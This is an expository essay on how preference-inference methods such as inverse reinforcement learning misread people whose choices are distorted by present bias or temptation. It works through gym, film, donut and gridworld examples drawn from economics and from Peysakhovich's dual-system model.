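# Inferring what a person wants when present bias, temptation or limited reasoning distorts their choices

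## How assistants read goals from behaviour, and why people depart from their own plans

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists face this problem when they estimate demand from purchases, and engineers face it when they build a video site that picks the next clip from a viewer's history. An *assistant* is any system that infers somebody's goals and then acts on them, such as a recommender, which chooses what to show next. The *agent* is the person whose goals the system infers, not the system. Most assistants are built on the assumption that people choose what they want, apart from some random error. This is often accurate enough, but it fails when people systematically depart from their own plans, because the assistant can then infer the wrong goal and act on it.

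Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difficulty of inferring wants from behaviour with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without quite noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping, even while reaching for the last few, that somebody will take the bowl away. The nearly empty bowl is consistent with both. If it had held salad, the host could have refilled it without this doubt.

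This problem can arise without a profit motive like that of platforms, which earn money from attention. The host in this story only wants the guest to be happy, but takes eating as proof of wanting, and so brings more crisps and makes matters worse. Banning crisps from parties would not solve this, because many guests enjoy them and the foods that cause trouble differ from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the guest as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, and they count the reflective side's wishes as what the guest actually wants. Such wishes, which a person endorses in advance or on thinking it over, are the person's *considered preferences*. Treating them as the person's true aims is an assumption, though an easy one to accept in the case of crisps.

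### Choice as a calculation that can run backwards

A host can guess. An assistant needs an explicit account of how wanting turns into doing, so that it can work back from the doing. The usual account starts from a Markov decision process, which describes a situation as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym as their example. Someone stands at the entrance and can buy a membership or go home. A person who has bought one can exercise or go home, and a person who has exercised gets to enjoy the benefits. In symbols, a Markov decision process is a tuple

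(S, A, τ, R, γ)

where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The last two entries describe the agent.

R is the reward function. It gives a number for each state and action, and the number measures how much the agent values taking that action there:

R : S × A → ℝ

Effort and boredom count as negative rewards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a whole course of action is worth R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. The value of a single action, Q*(s, a), is the discounted total an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on.

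Real people do not pick the best action every time, so most models add noise through the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the agent in that state, and α is the choice precision. Many papers write α as β, which can be confusing because β is also the standard symbol for present bias. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. If one action is worth 1 more than its only alternative, the agent takes it 73% of the time at α = 1 and over 99% of the time at α = 5.

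*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains that economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and interpret it differently. Economists assume that the agent always makes the best choice, and that its behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see the passing considerations behind it. Computer scientists tend to derive the formula by giving the agent a direct preference for varied behaviour. The economists' version also assumes that, given what the observer can see, the passing considerations at one moment are unrelated to those at the next, so it can't represent a person who errs in the same direction every evening.

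Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the backward step. It means estimating a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how the agent chooses. One common version tries out candidate reward functions and keeps the one under which the observed choices were most likely:

R̂ = argmax_R ∏_t P(a_t | s_t ; R)

Several reward functions can tie for the best fit, even with unlimited data. The inferred reward function also depends on the model of how people choose that is used in P. When that model assumes a fixed reward function, exponential discounting (the γ, γ², γ³ pattern above) and optimal planning up to softmax noise, the method is called *rational-actor inference*.

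Inferring goals from behaviour can work very well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Route choice suits the assumption that people follow their own plans, because few drivers plan one route and then take another against their better judgement.

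### Why only one kind of discounting keeps a plan intact

The gym example is harder because of the discount factor γ. Almost everyone prefers a reward sooner to the same reward later, but the way a reward's weight falls with delay matters. A discount function d(t) describes this by giving the weight of a reward t steps away. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor at each step. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Laibson's 1997 article on saving, *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imitated that shape with a simpler function that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to model altruism between generations. This *quasi-hyperbolic* function has the values 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary patience. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening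 right now, and the resulting extra weight on the present is called *present bias*. When β = 1, the function is exponential.

One reward arrives tomorrow and another the day after. The table gives the later reward's weight as a fraction of the earlier one's, first as the agent sees it today and then as the agent will see it tomorrow.

| Discounting | Weight at delay t | Later against earlier, seen today | Later against earlier, seen tomorrow |
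|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | γ | γ |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + t) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, then βδ^t | δ | βδ |

The fraction stays the same overnight only in the exponential row. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that only exponential discount functions have this property. A plan is a set of trades between dates, and the agent will still want to carry it out later only if the terms of those trades stay the same as the dates approach. This requires every remaining weight to be multiplied by the same constant as the present moves forward, which happens only for functions of the form k^t. An agent with any other discount function can make the best plan available today and prefer to drop it tomorrow despite having learned nothing new, which is called *time inconsistency*.

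Some dates matter more than others for reasons that don't upset a person's plans. Strotz imagines looking forward to champagne on 26 September. If the day matters because it is his birthday, its weight depends on the calendar date and stays the same as the day approaches. If it matters more only because it is getting closer, its weight depends on how far away it is, and this is what upsets plans. An assistant that sees someone buy champagne on the 25th can't tell from the purchase alone which case applies.

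A small present bias can reverse a choice. In *Sophisticated present bias*, a textbook chapter, Collins takes β = 0.95 and δ = 0.95 and offers a choice between $100 next week and $110 the week after. Today the two are worth 90.25 and 94.31, so the agent plans to wait. A week later the $100 is worth its full 100 and the $110 is worth 99.28, so the agent takes the $100. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example about unpleasant work in *Doing It Now or Later*, their 1999 article on procrastination. Given a choice between seven hours of it on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, they write, virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven, but most people asked on the morning of 1 April would put it off. They appeal to the reader's experience here rather than to data, though Skalse and Abate point out that people in experiments do show the sort of reversals that hyperbolic discounting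 predicts.

### Three agents at the gym

In the gym example, buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so it weights rewards at successive steps by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

At the entrance, the agent values the full plan of buying a membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going straight home is worth 0, and buying the membership only to go home is worth −1, so the agent buys. Once inside, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent prefers to go home, which is worth 0. The gym hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing new. At the entrance, a unit of later enjoyment counted for two thirds as much as a unit of effort, so the 30 units of enjoyment outweighed the 16 units of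 effort by 20 to 16. Inside, a unit of enjoyment counts for only half as much, so the effort outweighs the enjoyment by 16 to 15.

The agent's response to this depends on how much it foresees, and Skalse and Abate define three types. A *naive* agent does not foresee the change of mind. At every step it makes the best plan, assumes it will stick to that plan, and takes the first action, so it buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* agent knows what its later self will do and reasons backwards from the end. It sees that it would not exercise once inside and that buying a membership would only lead to a loss of 1, so it goes home without buying. A *resolute* agent acts throughout on the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.

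All three have the same reward function and the same discount function. Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting they would also behave alike, because the three definitions then reduce to ordinary optimal choice. Without exponential discounting, "best policy" no longer has a single meaning, and Skalse and Abate leave open which type fits people best. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People check in to clinics to stop themselves drinking, which takes some foresight, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

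Suppose an assistant watches the agents at the gym and infers their goals by assuming they are rational. The sophisticated agent never joins, but an agent who doesn't discount at all would also stay out if it disliked exercise enough to give it a reward below −29. The assistant therefore can't tell the sophisticated agent from someone who simply dislikes exercise. It might conclude that the sophisticated agent would rather not hear about gyms, even though that agent, if asked at the entrance, would rank buying a membership and exercising above going home. The naive agent buys a membership and doesn't use it, which has a total reward of −1, compared with 0 for staying out. No exponential discounter with these rewards would choose that at any value of γ, so the assistant has to treat the purchase as a mistake or decide that the agent likes buying memberships. Only the resolute agent's behaviour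 points the assistant towards the right goal.

One might expect foresight at least to bring behaviour closer to what a person wants. It does so when the cost comes first. Suppose someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film, and suppose the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and, for the one with Johnny Depp, 13. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the naive agent of O'Donoghue and Rabin puts the report off each week in the belief that next week will do, and ends up missing the Depp film. The sophisticated agent sees that coming and writes the report on the second Saturday, giving up a film worth 5. (A person without present bias would write it on the first and give up 3.)

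When the reward comes first, foreseeing one's own lapses makes the outcome worse. Suppose the same people have a coupon for only one of the four films. A person without present bias waits for the Depp film. The naive agent also intends to wait, but gives in in the third week, when a film worth 8 now beats the Depp film, whose value of 13 is halved because it is a week away. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 8 in the third week. In the second week that 8 would count as only 4, so it would take the 5 instead. In the first week that 5 counts as only 2.5, so it uses the coupon on the film worth 3. An assistant that inferred tastes from the film chosen would conclude that this person likes the worst film best.

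### Paying for fewer options

Choosing to have fewer options is a sign of present bias. In the standard theory of the consumer, a person cannot gain by having fewer choices, since they can ignore any option they don't want. Yet Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, observe that people often give up choices. Their favourite example is the Christmas club, a savings scheme for December's spending that for many years paid no interest and so looked worse than an ordinary savings account in every respect. Strotz similarly chose to have his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he notes that he could have used the interest.

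*Commitment devices* are restrictions that people place on their own later choices. *Commitment Contracts*, by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, defines them a little more widely, as any arrangement a person enters into to make it easier to fulfil his or her own future plans. The review finds growing evidence that people want such arrangements and change their behaviour under them. Knowing that someone wants a commitment device could help an observer infer their preferences. Laibson argues that only people with time-inconsistent preferences would want one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin call commitment devices "smoking guns" for that reason.

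Suppose the gym offers a contract at the entrance under which a member who goes home without exercising pays a penalty of 2 on the spot. Inside, exercising is still worth −1, but going home is now worth −2, so the sophisticated agent would exercise. Knowing this at the entrance, it values membership at 1 and signs. It would even pay a fee of just under 1 for the contract, though it never expects to pay the penalty. The person who dislikes exercise turns the contract down, so the offer distinguishes two people who had behaved identically at the door. An exponential discounter who likes the gym would exercise anyway and has no reason to pay a fee. The naive agent has no reason to pay one either, because it fully expects to exercise without the contract.

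A person's willingness to be bound does not prove that the binding is good for them. Shefrin and Thaler make this point against Strotz with the example of a man who prefers fish for dinner at three in the afternoon but prefers meat at dinner time. He shops at three and knows his preference will change. The discount function does not determine whether he should buy the fish. Buying it makes sense only if the afternoon preference is in some sense the right one, as it plausibly is for a diner who always orders too much when hungry and would order sensibly by telephone a few hours earlier. To address this, they modelled the person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, one for each period, who care only about the moment. The model was published in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted it among Thaler's main contributions when he won the economics prize. It is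 also a forerunner of the model that gives the party guest an impulsive and a reflective side.

Some commitment devices are much better evidence than others that people want to limit their own future spending. Laibson notes that over two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 was in forms that are hard to spend quickly, such as pensions and houses, and he suggests that this illiquidity helps people save. But people also buy houses to live in, and pensions come with tax relief, as he acknowledges. The Christmas club that paid no interest is better evidence because it offered savers so few other benefits.

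The absence of a commitment device is even weaker evidence. Naive agents don't look for one because they don't foresee their own present bias. Strotz thought present bias was nearly universal, and he argued that commitments are scarce because people don't know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they will give something up to keep their options open. An assistant that took the absence of a commitment as a sign of steady preferences would misread both naive people and those who want flexibility.

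Even a signed commitment contract needs careful interpretation. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment can do harm when people choose the wrong contract, and presents evidence that they frequently do because they misjudge their own inconsistency. In the gym example, suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the agent is partly aware of its bias, so it wants a penalty but doesn't see that this one is too small. Once the agent is inside, exercising is worth −1 and leaving is worth −0.5, so it goes home, having paid both the membership fee and the penalty.

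## How an assistant that assumes rationality mistakes a temptation for a goal

The gym agent changed its mind because the same rewards looked different from the entrance and from inside. Dual-system models explain such changes differently. They give one person two reward functions, both always active, and treat behaviour as a compromise between them. *System 1* refers to a fast, automatic process that favours immediate gratification, and *system 2* to a slower, deliberate one that can take distant consequences into account. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, warns against reading these labels literally, as two people fighting in somebody's head. He shows that an assistant that watches such a person and assumes they are rational can mistake the temptation for the goal.

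### The price of resisting a donut

His example is a dieter who has to choose between a donut and a kale smoothie.

| Snack | System 1's reward, r₁ | System 2's reward, r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale smoothie | 0 | 1 |

Research on learning suggests why the two columns might differ. If system 1 learns mainly from direct experience, a few donuts are enough to teach it that donuts taste good, while the harm to the diet comes too late for it to learn from. System 2 can infer that harm without having experienced it.

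The person can override system 1, but only at a *control cost*, which is proportional to how much system 1 gives up:

control cost of a = ψ × [r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)]

Here a\* is the available option with the highest system 1 reward, which is the donut, and ψ measures how hard self-control is for this person. The person chooses whatever gives the highest system 2 reward after subtracting the control cost:

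V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × [r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)]

The donut has V = −1, since eating it requires no self-control. The kale has V = 1 − ψ. So the person chooses kale when ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow. Both systems discount the future exponentially, but system 1 discounts more steeply (γ₁ < γ₂). The donut is now worth −γ₂ and the kale γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the person chooses kale when ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With the discount factors that Peysakhovich uses later in the paper, γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, this threshold is 3.3. Anyone whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 eats the donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

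Each system is time-consistent by itself, but their sum is not, because a day's delay reduces system 1's contribution to the choice by 40% and system 2's by only 1%. For a snack t days away, the threshold for ψ is 2(γ₂/γ₁)^t, which is 2 for today, 3.3 for tomorrow, 5.4 for two days away and 9.0 for three days away. Because the threshold keeps growing, the person would choose kale however large ψ is, if the choice came far enough ahead.

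Earlier dual-self models lacked this gradual fading. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) paired a patient long-run self with a series of short-run selves, much like Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doers. That is enough to produce reversals. A person choosing between one extra unit of consumption next period and two the period after picks the two, because the current short-run self gets nothing either way and doesn't resist. If the choice is between one unit now and two next period, the person may take the one. But setting γ₁ to zero makes the kale threshold jump from 2 to infinity overnight.

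In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) criticize their own earlier assumption that the short-run self lives for exactly one period. It implies that a commitment made one period before a temptation can be very valuable and one made in the same period is worthless, whether a period lasts a month or a minute. It also implies that the interest rate people apply to future money drops once and then stays constant. The evidence they cite shows a more gradual decline. When Myerson and Green asked people how much money now would be as good as a hypothetical $1,000 later, the answers implied an interest rate of 132% over roughly the first week, 41% between one month and six months, and about 7% between ten and twenty-five years. A study with real payments also found a gradual decline, though a smaller one. Fudenberg and Levine therefore let the short-run self give the future some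 weight, though less than the long-run self does. γ₁ serves the same purpose in Peysakhovich's model. He also lets the two systems have different reward functions and extends the model to any Markov decision process.

### What rational-actor inference recovers

Peysakhovich gives the two thresholds but does not work through cases on either side of them. This example applies his formulas to a person with ψ = 3. When choosing for today, the person values the kale at 1 − 3 = −2 and the donut at −1, and so eats the donut. When ordering for tomorrow, the person values the kale at 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81 and the donut at −0.99, and so orders kale.

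An assistant that sees only today's snack will conclude that this person prefers donuts. Rearranging the formula for V shows exactly what it has found:

V(a) = [r₂(a) + ψr₁(a)] − ψr₁(a\*)

The last term is the same whatever the person picks, so today they choose as a rational person with reward function r₂ + ψr₁ would. Rational-actor inference estimates this sum, which is 2 for the donut and 1 for the kale when ψ = 3. The assistant can use these numbers to predict correctly what the person will eat today, but it makes a mistake when it uses them to decide what to bring.

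If the assistant brings donuts, system 2 receives −1. If it had brought kale and no donuts, system 2 would have received 1, so the mistake lowers system 2's payoff by two units. Bringing kale as well as donuts is no better than bringing donuts alone, because this person will eat the donut anyway. If the kitchen is already full of donuts, bringing another box does no further harm in the model.

Observing more snacks chosen on the spot would only make the assistant more confident in its mistake, because all of those choices reflect r₂ + ψr₁. The order for tomorrow is different evidence because the delay reduces system 1's influence on it. An assistant that assumes rational choice can't account for that effect, so it has to explain the kale as noise or a change of taste. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a similar division in users of recommender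 systems, where system 2 decides whether to open the platform and system 1 determines how long the session lasts.

### The cost of a donut that nobody eats

A person with ψ = 1.5 resists the donut, because kale is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 today and the donut is worth −1. An assistant that assumes rationality correctly infers that this person prefers kale, but it also wrongly infers that the donut's presence does no harm. Resisting the donut lowers this person's utility by 1.5.

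| On offer today | ψ | The person eats | System 2's reward | Control cost | Reward net of control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kale only | any | kale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | kale | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 3 | donut | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Donut only | any | donut | −1 | 0 | −1 |

For the person with ψ = 1.5 who starts with only a donut, adding kale is worth half a unit, and then removing the donut is worth another 1.5. Three quarters of the possible improvement therefore comes from removing the donut, even though the person wouldn't eat it once kale was available.

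The idea that an unchosen option can hurt is older than Peysakhovich's model. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows that a craving will come at lunchtime. They consider how this person ranks menus in the morning, before eating anything. Someone who would rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both dishes regards the hamburger as a temptation. If the same person would still rather have both dishes on offer than only the hamburger, they expect to resist it. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, under four axioms, such rankings behave as if the person gave each menu A the value

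U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The function u ranks meals when each is the only option, and v measures how tempting each one is. Setting u = r₂ and v = ψr₁ gives Peysakhovich's one-shot formula. With ψ = 1.5, the kale-only menu is worth 1, the menu with both is worth −0.5, and the donut-only menu is worth −1. A person with these values resists the donut when both are available, but is worse off for having to resist. With ψ = 3, the menu with both and the donut-only menu are each worth −1, because this person would eat the donut from either.

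Gul and Pesendorfer's distinctive axiom requires that a person never rank a combined menu above the better of its two parts or below the worse. Only the most tempting item on a menu then matters, so a table with ten donuts is no harder to resist than a table with one. They acknowledge that temptations might add up, but they excluded this to stay close to the standard theory. The axiom also rules out guilt, as when someone would rather be handed a brownie than choose it over an apple.

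Gul and Pesendorfer's approach lets an observer draw a clearer conclusion about welfare than Strotz's does. In Strotz's, the person's preferences change between morning and lunch, so taking the hamburger off the menu pleases one self and frustrates another. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout and is better off without the hamburger. Peysakhovich claims a similar advantage for his model, provided that system 2's reward is the person's true utility. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption about the reflective side.

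In *Temptation*, a survey of these models, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) consider someone who is trying to eat fewer calories. At the table, this person chooses like a standard maximiser with a taste for high-calorie meals. Only their choice of menu distinguishes them from someone who enjoys such meals without regret. An assistant that records what people order, but not which restaurants they avoid, therefore can't tell the two apart.

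An assistant that relies on menu choices to detect temptation can miss people too. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Casari in which 65% of subjects reversed their choice between $100 and a later $110 when both payments moved closer. Of those who reversed, 61.5% chose to commit themselves when doing so was free, but only 17.9% did when it took $2 off the later payment. An assistant that waited for people to pay for a commitment would have overlooked more than four in five of the subjects who reversed.

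In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested in a laboratory whether people find it hard to resist temptations even when they succeed. Subjects earned money for a tedious attention task, and the temptation was to give up some of that money to read a sensational true story by somebody else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice, and the story for certain. A random mechanism gave the choice to some subjects who had asked not to have it, so Toussaert could see what they did with it.

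In one experiment, 23% to 36% of subjects (depending on how strictly they were classified) ranked having no access to a tempting story first, having a choice about reading it second, and having to read it last. Nearly all of them predicted that they would resist, and only one read the story when given the choice, compared with over 20% of the other subjects. The predictions matter because someone who expects to give in half the time would rank the options in the same order even if resisting took no effort. Only 2.5% of subjects had the ranking that standard present-bias models predict, in which people want the temptation gone because they expect to yield.

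Subjects also performed worse at the task when the story was available, which Toussaert treats as suggestive. A story is a mild temptation and the experiment doesn't estimate ψ, but it does show that people like the one in the second row of the table exist. To show why this matters, she gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. Calculations based on how many smokers quit or relapse would leave out the benefit to former smokers, who weren't going to smoke but no longer have to resist.

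### Temptations several steps away

Besides choosing what to eat, a dieter can avoid temptation by taking a different route home or staying out of the kitchen. To represent this, Peysakhovich moves from single choices to Markov decision processes. A policy π specifies the person's action in each state. For each system i (1 or 2), Vᵢ(s, π) is the value of following π from state s, and Qᵢ(s, a, π) is the value of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The best policy for system 1 alone is π₁\*.

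It is hard to say what system 1 loses when the person walks past a bakery, because that depends on whether the person would have gone in and bought something. Peysakhovich offers two assumptions, called a naive and a sophisticated system 1. These words had a slightly different meaning in the gym example, where a naive agent failed to foresee its own change of mind. Here the person plans correctly under both assumptions, which differ in the future the model uses to measure system 1's loss.

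With a *naive* system 1, the model measures the loss as if the person will follow π₁\* from the next step on. The reward for one step, net of control cost, is then

r₂(s, a) − ψ × [Q₁(s, π₁\*(s), π₁\*) − Q₁(s, a, π₁\*)]

and the value of a policy is this quantity for the current step plus the discounted value of what follows:

V(s, π) = r₂(s, π(s)) − ψ × [Q₁(s, π₁\*(s), π₁\*) − Q₁(s, π(s), π₁\*)] + γ₂ E[V(s′, π)]

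Here s′ is the next state. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly has s in the last term, which would leave the future out, but the method Peysakhovich describes uses s′. It applies standard methods twice, first to find system 1's best policy and then to find the best policy for the adjusted reward with system 2's discount rate.

The person therefore acts like a rational agent whose rewards include a penalty for passing up donuts. But the penalty depends on where the donuts are. If the bakery moves, the adjusted reward for every nearby street changes, and an assistant that had learned the old rewards as fixed tastes would keep using them when they no longer apply.

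With a *sophisticated* system 1, the model measures the loss against what the person will really do:

V(s, π) = V₂(s, π) − ψ × [V₁(s, π₁\*) − V₁(s, π)]

Nothing the person does changes V₁(s, π₁\*), so in any given state they act to maximise the *compromise objective* V₂ + ψV₁. This no longer reduces to one reward function with one discount rate, because the two parts shrink at different speeds. Peysakhovich adapts value iteration, a standard method that improves its estimates of each state's value over repeated sweeps, so that it keeps separate estimates for the two systems:

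1. For every state and action, compute Q₁ = E[r₁ + γ₁V₁(s′)] and Q₂ = E[r₂ + γ₂V₂(s′)].
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q₂ + ψQ₁.
3. Set V₁ and V₂ for that state to the Q₁ and Q₂ of the chosen action, and repeat until nothing changes.

Written out, the quantity in the second step is

Q(s, a, π) = r₂(s, a) + ψr₁(s, a) + γ₂E[V₂(s′, π)] + ψγ₁E[V₁(s′, π)]

The paper's section on inference omits both ψs from this expression, although its derivation and algorithm include them. Leaving them out would fix the strength of temptation at 1 for everyone.

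Peysakhovich writes that each sweep improves the policy, so the method must converge when there are finitely many states. This guarantee looks weaker than the one for ordinary value iteration, because an action that is better as seen from one state can be worse as seen from another. If the sweeps do converge, they reach a policy that the person has no reason to abandon in any state, given what they will do in the others. This is close to Skalse and Abate's definition of a sophisticated agent.

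### Why the agent walks around the donut

In Peysakhovich's test case, the agent moves one square at a time on a grid, in any of four directions. One square holds a donut and another a kale smoothie, and reaching either ends the walk. The rewards are the same as the dieter's, with γ₂ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.6 and ψ = 5. From one corner, system 1's best policy is to go to the donut, and system 2's is to take the shortest path to the kale. The compromise agent takes a longer route to the kale that keeps away from the donut.

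The two discount rates explain the detour. Each extra step on the way to the kale reduces the kale's value to system 2 by only 1%, while each step away from the donut reduces the donut's pull on system 1 by 40%. With a naive system 1, these settings imply that a step directly away from the donut has a control cost of 3.2 when the donut is on the next square and 0.7 when it is four squares away. The agent therefore gives up little by keeping its distance from the start, and it avoids a larger control cost later. Peysakhovich describes this as a form of precommitment, and avoiding a street because it has a bakery is an everyday example.

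The width of the detour depends on what the model assumes about system 1. With the sophisticated version, the agent passes exactly one step away from the donut, and with the naive version it stays much farther away. Peysakhovich explains the difference with a smaller game. The agent can stop now or go on. If it goes on, it can stop in the next period or go on again and get a donut.

He gives no numbers, so suppose that ψ = 0.9, that stopping gives both systems a reward of 0, and that the donut and the discount rates are as before. In the second period, the agent loses 0.9 by refusing the donut and 1 by eating it, so it refuses. If system 1 is naive, stopping in the first period deprives it of a donut it expected one period later, at a control cost of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the agent instead goes on and refuses later, it loses 0.9, or 0.89 after one period's discounting, so it stops at once.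 If system 1 is sophisticated, it gets no donut on either path, so stopping early gives up nothing extra and saves nothing.

A long detour around a temptation shows an observer that resisting at close range is hard for someone, but not how far ahead their system 1 can see, because a system 1 with foresight can produce the same control costs as a short-sighted one. Fudenberg and Levine's own model measures system 1's loss naively, against a future without self-control. In the *Supplement to "Timing and Self-Control"*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) also consider short-run selves who correctly foresee how much self-control the person will use, with a new control cost for each new short-run self. They prove that the two methods give the same total when control cost is proportional to the loss, as it is in Peysakhovich's model. In the small game, their version with foresight would also put the control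 cost of going on and then refusing at 0.89. Peysakhovich's sophisticated formula differs because it counts system 1's loss once, as it looks from the current state, and adds no new control cost when the donut is within reach.

A temptation that stays in place is also harder to resist than one that passes. Fudenberg and Levine's example is a bottle of wine, which will still be there tomorrow if the person doesn't open it tonight. Suppose again that ψ = 0.9 and system 1 is naive. If a colleague comes by once with a tray of donuts, the loss from declining is 0.9 and the loss from accepting is 1, so the person declines. If the tray stays on the counter, the loss from declining is only 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, because system 1 can still expect a donut tomorrow. But that loss recurs every day the donuts are there, and after three days it adds up to 1.08, more than the loss from eating one. So the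 person eats one straight away. An assistant that assumes a fixed reward for donuts would infer from the first choice that the person dislikes donuts and from the second that they like them.

### What the assistant learns from the walks

For the inference experiment, Peysakhovich generated data from agents whose goals he knew. He created one data set with a naive system 1 and another with a sophisticated one, sampling 50 walks that could start from any square except the two with snacks. The agents chose by the softmax rule with a choice precision of α = 100 (the paper writes this as β = 0.01 and divides by it). At that precision, an agent with two options picks the one worth 0.05 more over 99% of the time, so the data had very little noise.

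Peysakhovich then used inverse reinforcement learning to fit three models to each data set. One assumed a rational agent, one a naive system 1 and one a sophisticated system 1. He gave all three the true discount rates and plenty of data to show that rational-actor inference fails even under good conditions. The results are averages over 16 repetitions.

| Model fitted | Data from an agent with a naive system 1 | Data from an agent with a sophisticated system 1 |
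|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | wrong: the agent likes donuts | wrong: the agent likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | right: only system 1 likes donuts | wrong |
| Sophisticated system 1 | right order of preferences | right: only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model gives the donut a positive reward because the agents eat it whenever they start close to it, and Peysakhovich argues that no other reward could explain this. But agents that start further away take a detour to the kale that keeps them further from the donut than necessary. A rational agent would step around the donut's square, since reaching it ends the walk, but would have no reason to stay further away than that. The detour is the clearest sign in the data that the agents are avoiding something, and the rational model cannot represent this avoidance.

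Fitting the sophisticated model to data from the naive agent still put the preferences in the right order, but fitting the naive model to data from the sophisticated agent was as misleading as assuming rationality. Peysakhovich doesn't explain the asymmetry. He thinks the naive assumption is more psychologically plausible, and he leaves the question to experiments. On these results, a designer who didn't know which assumption held would do better with the sophisticated model, which got the order right both times. However, a single grid with two snacks is weak evidence for a general rule.

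The correctly specified models also had advantages that a real assistant would lack. If γ₁ and γ₂ were equal, the person would act at every distance like a rational agent with the reward r₂ + ψr₁, and no number of walks could separate the two rewards. The method can tell a temptation from a goal only because the temptation fades faster with distance. In the experiment the two rates were far apart, the models were given both, and the data included some agents that started near the donut and others that started far from it. An assistant that sees people only at the counter and has to guess how quickly their temptations fade would find it much harder to tell a temptation from a goal. In 2016 Owain Evans and two colleagues had tackled part of that problem by inferring people's biases together with their preferences.

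Inference is also computationally demanding, because the program has to work out the agent's whole policy again each time it tries a new set of rewards. Rational-actor methods can use shortcuts to find which changes to the rewards improve the fit, but these rely on assumptions that don't hold for dual-system agents. Searches that made only local improvements ended in poor solutions, so Peysakhovich used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate answers and combines them to make new ones. This was slow even with only a handful of unknown rewards.

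Peysakhovich simulated all the agents with the same model that he then fitted to them. The experiment shows that the method can recover goals if people behave as the model assumes, but it gives no evidence that they do. He also kept both reward functions fixed, although he notes that in reality both systems keep learning.

### Which utility falls

Peysakhovich states in the abstract that rational-actor inference can suggest interventions that reduce the agent's overall utility. The experiment infers the wrong sign for the donut's reward but doesn't include an intervention. The harm follows by argument, because an assistant that used this reward to choose between giving the person a donut and giving them nothing would give them the donut.

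In that case the conclusion holds whichever way one measures utility. With no donut around, both systems receive 0 and there is nothing to resist. Once the assistant brings one, the person with ψ = 5 can eat it, for a system 2 reward of −1, or refuse it at a control cost of 5. They eat it, so system 2's reward falls by 1, whether or not one subtracts control cost.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the same person faces a donut and a kale smoothie, and an assistant that has correctly identified system 2's goal uses reminders to get them to choose the kale. System 2's reward rises from −1 to 1. But unless the reminders also make resisting easier, the person incurs a control cost of 5, and the net reward falls from −1 to −4. If the assistant instead removes the donut before the person sees it, both measures rise to 1.

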